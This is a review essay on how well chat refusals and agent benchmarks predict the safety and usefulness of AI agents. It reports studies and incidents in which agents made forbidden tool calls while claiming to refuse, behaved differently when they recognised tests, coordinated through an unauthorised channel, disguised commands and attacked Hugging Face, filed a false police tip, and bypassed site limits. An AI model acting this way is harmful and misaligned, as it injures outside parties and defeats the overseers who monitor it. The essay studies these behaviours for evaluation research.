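Every model refused less often as an agent. The drop was 23 percentage points for GPT-4o and about seven for the Claude models. A refusal rate also doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 both refused about 1% of the agent tasks, but Mistral's average score for completing them was 82% and GPT-3.5's was 62%.

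These models are now more than two years old. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes a more closely matched comparison, though with fairly small open-weight models. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure from the user. A program checks every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, such as submitting an order with the required approval left blank.

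The table shows the results for the ordinary tool version, with 384 harmful requests per model. The last column is calculated from the rates Gupta and colleagues published.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests it refused in chat | Unsafe call on its other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
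| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen refused slightly more requests in chat than Command R did. But when it had tools, Qwen made unsafe tool calls on about half of the requests it had refused in chat, five times Command R's rate. Across the five models, the Pearson correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls is −0.13. With only five models, this estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.85.

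The tool prompts include requests for particular tools, while the chat prompts never mention tools, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools. Pressure from the user had a smaller effect. It raised Qwen's rate from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, but didn't raise the other three models' rates.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by measuring a signal that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is linked to refusing. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other four models. In most cases where it prevented an unsafe call, the model made no call at all rather than a safe one. The weaker signal therefore seems to be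 part of the explanation, but it mainly affects whether a model acts rather than how safely.

Stronger models can have similar weaknesses. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 models more open to harmful misuse in some tests where they operated a computer.

### Models that are safe because they rarely act

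A model can avoid unsafe calls by rarely using its tools. Command R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A company that chose Command R for its low rate of unsafe calls might get an agent that does little work.

Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern in six leading models from around the start of 2026. Their 17,420 runs cover six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and employment. With standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the harmful scenarios, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls 11% to 24% of the time.

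That last range is low partly because of how the test works. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden, so a model that starts to act on a harmful request has almost no safe options. Doing nothing is usually the right response to such a request, so Claude's 80% is an advantage, but it doesn't show that Claude could tell permitted calls from forbidden ones in the middle of a task.

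The study's main measure is how often an agent's final message refuses a request even though the agent has made a forbidden call. In one run, a model queried and exported protected data while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols. In roughly 4,500 runs, the system prompt told models to check that every action was authorised. Models still refused and made a forbidden call in 219 of these runs, and all six did so at least once. When the prompt instead encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

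Some of these agents may have looked up a record and then refused to share it. That is better than sharing it, but the agent still opened a record it wasn't allowed to see. An evaluator who read only the final message would count the run as safe.

The wording of the system prompt greatly affected the results. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the prompt stressed authorisation, 31% with standard instructions and 16% when the prompt encouraged tool use. DeepSeek rose from last place with standard instructions to second when the prompt encouraged tool use, mainly because it unexpectedly made fewer calls. A single chat score can't predict all of these results. A harness's developer writes its system prompt, so the harness can affect propensity as well as ability. On ShellBench, however, failed safety checks depended much more on the model than on the harness.

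### Can questions catch the worst models?

A refusal in chat has some predictive value. All five models that Gupta and colleagues tested were less likely to make an unsafe call on requests they had refused in chat than on those they hadn't. Llama's rate of unsafe calls was 23% on requests it had refused and 48% on the others, while Qwen's was 52% and 62%. Some requests are more obviously harmful than others, and models are more likely to refuse those both in chat and when acting as agents.

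The *AgentHarm* comparison is the best evidence that chat refusals can also rank models by how often they refuse as agents, since all four models ranked in the same order on both tests. If the two orders were unrelated, they would match by chance one time in 24. The evidence is still weak, because the three Claude models were within seven points of each other on both tests. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added text designed to weaken the models' safeguards, Claude 3 Haiku refused the most as an agent and Claude 3 Opus refused the most in chat. GPT-4o refused the least in every comparison.

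This suggests that developers could use chat questions as a quick first screen, rejecting any model that readily agrees to harmful requests and running agent tests only on the rest. The screen would only need to catch the worst models, not rank the good ones.

Gupta and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on chat refusal rates to predict how safely an agent will act. Qwen made the most unsafe calls despite having the second-highest refusal rate in chat. Any cut-off strict enough to reject Qwen would also have rejected Command R and Gemma, which made the fewest unsafe calls. Poor chat results are a good reason to investigate a model further, but agent tests are still needed when chat results are good.

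Asking a model questions instead of running it as an agent also saves less money than it seems to. Cartagena and Teixeira spent about $120 on some 17,500 runs, which is less than a cent each and roughly the cost of a GPQA question. Their tools were simulated, and a typical run needed only a few model responses. Long, realistic tasks cost far more, but a developer can afford to check a model's first few tool calls.

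The evidence that questionnaires about values predict behaviour is weaker. Cartagena and Teixeira cite a study by Xu and colleagues in which models' stated views disagreed with their choices in described situations more than 30% of the time. The two therefore agreed less than 70% of the time, and if each question had two options, unrelated answers would agree half the time. The choices were also only text rather than actions.

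Asking a model to predict its own actions works only if the model can predict them and reports its prediction honestly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider both strong assumptions. They point out that models often give different answers when a researcher rewords the same situation. If a model predicts two different actions for one situation, at least one prediction must be wrong.

### When a model recognises a test

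*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It can distort the results of a propensity test if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Suppose model A never breaks a rule in sessions it recognises as tests, but breaks it in 10% of all other sessions. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, it will break the rule in 2% of tests and 10% of real sessions. Model B breaks the rule in 5% of both. The test would rank A as safer, although A breaks the rule twice as often in real use.

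A multiple-choice question about babysitting hardly resembles a real request, but a test that gives the model tools and places it in a simulated company with fictional staff can look artificial too.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model classified 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, which included both chats and agents' work. The AUROC, the chance that a model gives a test transcript a higher "test" score than a transcript of real use, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model did better than its older ones. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' transcripts, so agent tests may be easier to recognise than tests in general.

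These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test during their work, because the researchers asked the models directly. The real transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's private traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the ratings, and every model tested tended to rate Claude's transcripts as more like real use.

Models sometimes say, without being asked, that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. This is a lower bound on how often it recognised the test, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

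Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning changed how often the models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. Recognising a test may matter more for actions than for answers, but the two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the effect varied between models in both size and direction.

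A model might also behave worse in a test because it assumes nothing real is at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes cybersecurity evaluations in which the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

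A model's belief that it is in a simulation may not fully explain such attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript from these incidents to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

### Two cases from 2026

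Two incidents illustrate conduct that can arise only when a model is able to act. Neither shows that question tests had predicted anything different.

The first took place in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of how well agents could break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board over five days. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

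The attack developed gradually. A mistake in the benchmark had given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they began looking for a way to pass anyway. The early messages were mostly questions and requests for help. Later, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments that produced information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

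Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask a model whether it would attack another company, but reproducing an impossible task, a message board full of other agents and three days of growing cooperation would be much harder. Reading the agents' records afterwards has limits too. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had disguised some of their commands on a small scale. METR's team had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and relied heavily on AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

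The second case involves a single agent and a much simpler task. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude in its evaluations and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and included a police tip form. Claude submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained none.

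Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms. If asked whether it would send the police a false tip, the model might well have said no, but during the test the form was one more part of a web page to try out. The police treated the tip as spam and didn't investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

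In other incidents in the report, Claude exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the conduct occurred outside tests, when Anthropic's own staff were using the models. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

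## Do agent benchmarks predict real use any better?

Agent benchmarks usually rank agents well for work that closely resembles the benchmark tasks, but their rankings are less reliable for other kinds of work. Their scores also tend to overstate how much real work an agent can finish.

### From one agent benchmark to another

If all agent benchmarks measured the same ability, they would rank agents in nearly the same order. Bandel and colleagues tested this in 2026 with Exgentic, a project that evaluates general-purpose agents on six varied benchmarks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rank correlations between these benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.32 typically agree on which of two agents is better about 61% of the time, compared with about 83% for a correlation of 0.85.

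That range overlaps heavily with the results for question-answering benchmarks. Epoch AI's median for its mixed collection was 0.73, and the best of Yu and colleagues' question tests had a rank correlation of 0.90 with SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different models, but an agent benchmark doesn't seem to predict a very different agent benchmark any better than a good set of questions would.

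Rankings are much more stable within a single benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tried six ways of choosing tasks from each of eight agent benchmarks, and used agents' results on those tasks to predict how they would do on the full benchmark. The predicted and actual rankings had correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, even for agents in harnesses that the prediction method had no data on. In the least favourable test, the best way of choosing tasks still ordered 90% of agent pairs correctly.

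Predictions of the scores themselves were worse, with *R*² falling from 0.90 to 0.65 when the harness was new. On Online Mind2Web, *R*² was negative, meaning the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average score, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. A new harness can shift every agent's score without changing their order.

### A contest with hidden tasks

Developers can adjust their agents to a public benchmark, so a stricter test uses tasks the developers have never seen. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 149 teams signed up to build agents for industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in a building's chillers. Teams could change only the prompts the agent used to plan its work in the planning track, and only the code that carried out the plan in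 the execution track. The organisers scored entries on 11 public tasks, then ran each team's best-scoring entry on 11 hidden tasks about other kinds of equipment.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 95% interval | 0.36 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

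In planning, a team's public rank predicted its hidden rank fairly well. In execution, the interval for the correlation includes both zero and moderate positive values, but a strong correlation is unlikely.

The scores were also coarse. With 11 tasks, each was worth about nine percentage points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. The score of a team with a true success rate of 54% would have a standard error of about 15 points from the choice of tasks alone. Luck could therefore easily explain why the top team in the public execution ranking solved eight public tasks but five hidden ones, while two others solved five public tasks and seven hidden ones.

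The 11.3-point fall in planning scores amounts to little more than one task. The hidden tasks may have been harder. Each team could also make up to 50 attempts, so choosing its best public entry would have inflated the public scores, just as private testing can inflate an arena rating.

Even the final ranking depended on arbitrary choices. A measure meant to supply 10% of the total counted for almost nothing because the organisers left it on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other scores ran from 0 to 100. Correcting the mistake would have swapped first and second place. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 plausible ways of combining the scores, and 56% produced a different winner.

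Every entry used the same model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest compared harnesses and can't show whether a public ranking of models would carry over to hidden tasks. The best execution entries improved steps such as how the agent chose between responses and what it did after a failure. These changes may help on some kinds of equipment but not others.

### Ranking agents by how well their results carry over

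In June 2026, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, a group led from IBM, used this contest to argue that leaderboards should rank agents by predictive validity rather than by average score. By this they mean the correlation between agents' places on the tasks used to rank them and their places on new tasks. They propose three kinds of new task, from the mildest change to the most severe:

1. *Held-out tasks.* A random part of the benchmark, kept back when the agents are ranked. The researchers consider a good result here uninformative and a bad one damning.
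2. *Another kind of equipment.* A ranking based on chillers, for example, has to predict the ranking on hydraulic pumps.
3. *Reworded tasks.* The request keeps its meaning, but "Chiller 6" might become "Unit-CHX-06", or the user might add irrelevant details.

A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't rank individual agents. For that the researchers suggest a score for each agent *c*:

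$$PV(c) = \alpha \bar{Y}_c - \beta \sigma_c - \gamma \, \mathrm{IQR}_c$$

The first term rewards a high average score. The second penalises an agent whose rank changes a lot between the three tests, and the third penalises uneven results across tasks, measured by the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The researchers have not settled the weights or the form of the equation. The equation would need changes for benchmarks that mark tasks only as passed or failed, because the gap would be 1 for an agent that passes 74% of tasks and 0 for one that passes 76%.

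They also set out four results that they should find if they are right:

- The rank correlation between old and new tasks is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
- In at least 10% of random splits, the top three agents fall out of the top five on the held-out tasks.
- Agents with higher average scores have less stable rankings, with a correlation above 0.2.
- The top ten by the new score differs from the top ten by average score, with an overlap below 0.85. The overlap is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either.

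The group promises to publish its position as refuted if a controlled experiment doesn't produce these results. This makes the proposal more testable than most criticism of leaderboards, but two of the conditions are easier to meet than they seem. Two top tens that share nine agents have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, so replacing one agent is enough to meet the last condition.

The first condition could be met by noise. If *r* is the correlation between agents' true abilities on the old and new tasks, the correlation between their measured scores is about

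$$r_{\text{measured}} = r\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning how strongly each would correlate with scores from an equivalent set of tasks. With reliabilities of 0.8, a ranking that carries over perfectly would show a correlation of only 0.8 and appear to support the group's position. An experiment would need far more than 11 tasks on each side to avoid this.

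The group has not yet run the experiment and has no data connecting rankings to outcomes in a working plant, such as how often operators override an agent. All three tests also use only one benchmark. Its evidence so far concerns success rates more than rankings. In a study of industrial agents by Feng and colleagues, the pass rate was 84.1% on tasks about bearings and 42.7% on tasks about motors. The pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests used the vaguer language of real operators.

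### Faulty tasks and faulty marking

A benchmark can also predict badly because it marks agents wrongly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up a checklist based on two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and it should get credit only if it has completed the task. They assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven broke the first requirement and seven the second.

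An agent that returned empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some customers in these tasks ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An empty reply also leaves it unchanged, so it passes these tasks.

This flaw favours agents that rarely act, so it could rank one of them above an agent that helps more customers. Other faults inflated scores directly. An agent could get 100% on SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid software jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated agents' success by 31 percentage points because its checks tried too few kinds of input.

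Researchers have fixed some of these flaws. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks and published the other 26 as a clean set. Agents score much higher on the clean set, so benchmark errors had been understating their ability as well as overstating it.

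SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it can be to repair a benchmark thoroughly, because its tasks still had faults after human reviewers had screened them. An audit of 138 of the tasks led OpenAI to drop the benchmark in February 2026. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the bug report.

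OpenAI judged about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass as written, which leaves 418. Claude Fable 5's reported score of 95.0% would mean 475 passes, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the faulty tasks unless someone had repaired them first.

A model can pass a benchmark's tests by remembering published fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. A company's private code has no published fixes to remember, so a score that depends on memory will overestimate how well the model performs on that code.

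OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks have tests that reject correct work, which lowers scores, while others have tests so thin that incomplete work passes, which raises them.

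The rankings may still be useful despite these problems. Nearly half of the APTBench software questions that Yu and colleagues checked were faulty, yet the scores tracked agent results closely. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives results, using 484 tasks that work on Epoch's own equipment. Ganhotra (*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner set of tasks. The second score would especially help buyers, because it would show whether the models' ranking depends on the faulty tasks.

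### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most agent benchmarks report an average success rate, which doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. Someone who uses an agent for unsupervised work may need it to get a routine job right every time. Suppose an agent's chance of success on task *t* is *p*ₜ and its attempts are independent. Across *T* tasks, the chance that it succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task is on average

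$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

Three invented agents with the same average success rate can have very different results over five attempts:

| Agent | Average success | Succeeds at least once in five | Succeeds all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.8% | 17% |
| Always solves half the tasks, 40% chance on the rest | 70% | 96% | 51% |
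| Always solves 70% of tasks, never the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank these agents equally. The first would suit a programmer who can check each result and try again. The third would be better for processing refunds without supervision, as long as the company knew which requests not to give it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 15 models released over about two years. The team at Princeton University ran each model five times on every task in GAIA and in the clean set of tau-bench airline tasks. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers as far as they could, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

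Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. The researchers' overall measure of reliability, which combines consistency, resistance to disruption and how well an agent judges its own chances of success, rose only slightly over the two years. It improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Accuracy increased much more. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the request.

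Newer models' average stated confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. On GAIA, though, they were no better at telling which of their answers were right, and some of the latest models were worse. An agent that could tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong would be much more useful, because it could pass those cases to a person.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Their measure of consistency may contribute to this result. It averages

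$$(2p_t - 1)^2$$

over the tasks, which gives full marks for a task that an agent always solves and also for one that it always fails. A weak model can therefore score well by failing dependably.

The study shows that a higher average on an agent benchmark is weak evidence of a more dependable agent. Static benchmarks have the same problem when models answer each question only once. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness for each, so it can't show how reliable the models it tested would be elsewhere.

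### Code that passes the tests

Real users also apply standards that hidden tests leave out. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs by five models from 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of these repairs had passed the hidden tests. The four work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

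The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of the original human repairs they reviewed, even though the projects had merged all of them. Adjusted for this strictness, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some rejected repairs had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others failed to fix the bug or broke something else.

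Test scores also didn't reflect a difference in code quality between models. GPT-5 passed 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed 60, but GPT-5's code quality was clearly weaker than that of the Claude models.

A repair almost always had to pass the tests to be acceptable, though. The maintainers also reviewed repairs that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found an acceptable repair for only one of those tasks. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, because a model's repair can be wrong even when the task has an unfair test.

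The 24-point gap may be larger than a company would see in practice. The agents had one attempt and no comments from a reviewer, whereas a human contributor would normally revise and resubmit the work. Better instructions about style might have made some of the repairs unnecessary. All five models are also at least a year old.

### Paid projects and office work

The gap is wider outside programming. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief and files and the work a paid professional delivered. Human judges compare that work with the agent's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5%, which the paper contrasts with rapid progress on computer-use benchmarks.

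Scores have risen quickly since then. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 scores 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. These scores correspond to about 38, 20 and 15 projects, so Fable 5's lead is clear, but the gap between the other two could be chance. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because its tokens cost more. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% in July.

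One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to discover this.

An automated judge did poorly at this kind of inspection. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one to match human verdicts on four older models, then tested it on two new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to grade the work, so their scores may be too high even when their rankings are accurate.

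Time horizons didn't carry over to these projects either. On METR's mostly software tasks, agents fail more often when the work takes people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, they succeeded about as often or slightly more often on projects that had taken the professional longer. Agents could finish some programming and digital art that takes people hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A 12-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of the 12-hour jobs in another profession.

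Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a list of requirements. A month later, Epoch gave the test to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index and may well be the best models available, but leading the index doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's job.

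Hong and colleagues give several reasons for such gaps. Benchmark designers usually aim to separate new models from old ones rather than compare them with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train for the benchmark. Real work also requires an agent to find information that isn't in the instructions.

### The case for agent benchmarks

Despite these gaps, agent benchmarks may be better than question-answering benchmarks for choosing between agents, because they test tool use and error recovery directly. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two other benchmarks of professional work. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that an agent could take over a whole profession.

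Six models are in the top fifteen of both Arena's text ranking and its overall agent index. Among these six, the text rating was almost unrelated to the agent index, while the rating from agents' coding sessions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with it. A correlation that high is unlikely to be chance, even with only six models. But the comparison favours the coding ratings, because they come from the same site as the index and use similar signals, and some coding sessions probably count towards both.

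In the time-horizon forecasts by Ho and colleagues, however, the question-answering benchmark GPQA Diamond was a much better predictor than the agent benchmark SWE-bench Verified. But that test was small, and the forecasts were for performance on other benchmark tasks, not real use.

A better comparison would test whether question scores or agent scores for the same models more closely predict a real outcome. The Remote Labor Index could provide that outcome, but its latest chart has only eight models, and six of them completed fewer than 7% of the projects. Near the bottom, one project can change a model's rank. With eight models, it would also be hard to tell a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.6. A conclusive comparison would need index results from many more models, and higher success rates.

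A company can build its own agent benchmark from past jobs, run it in the harness it plans to use and have its staff judge the results. With 50 jobs and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points. That is too large to tell the leading models apart, but small enough to reveal an agent that succeeds on public tasks and fails on the company's own.
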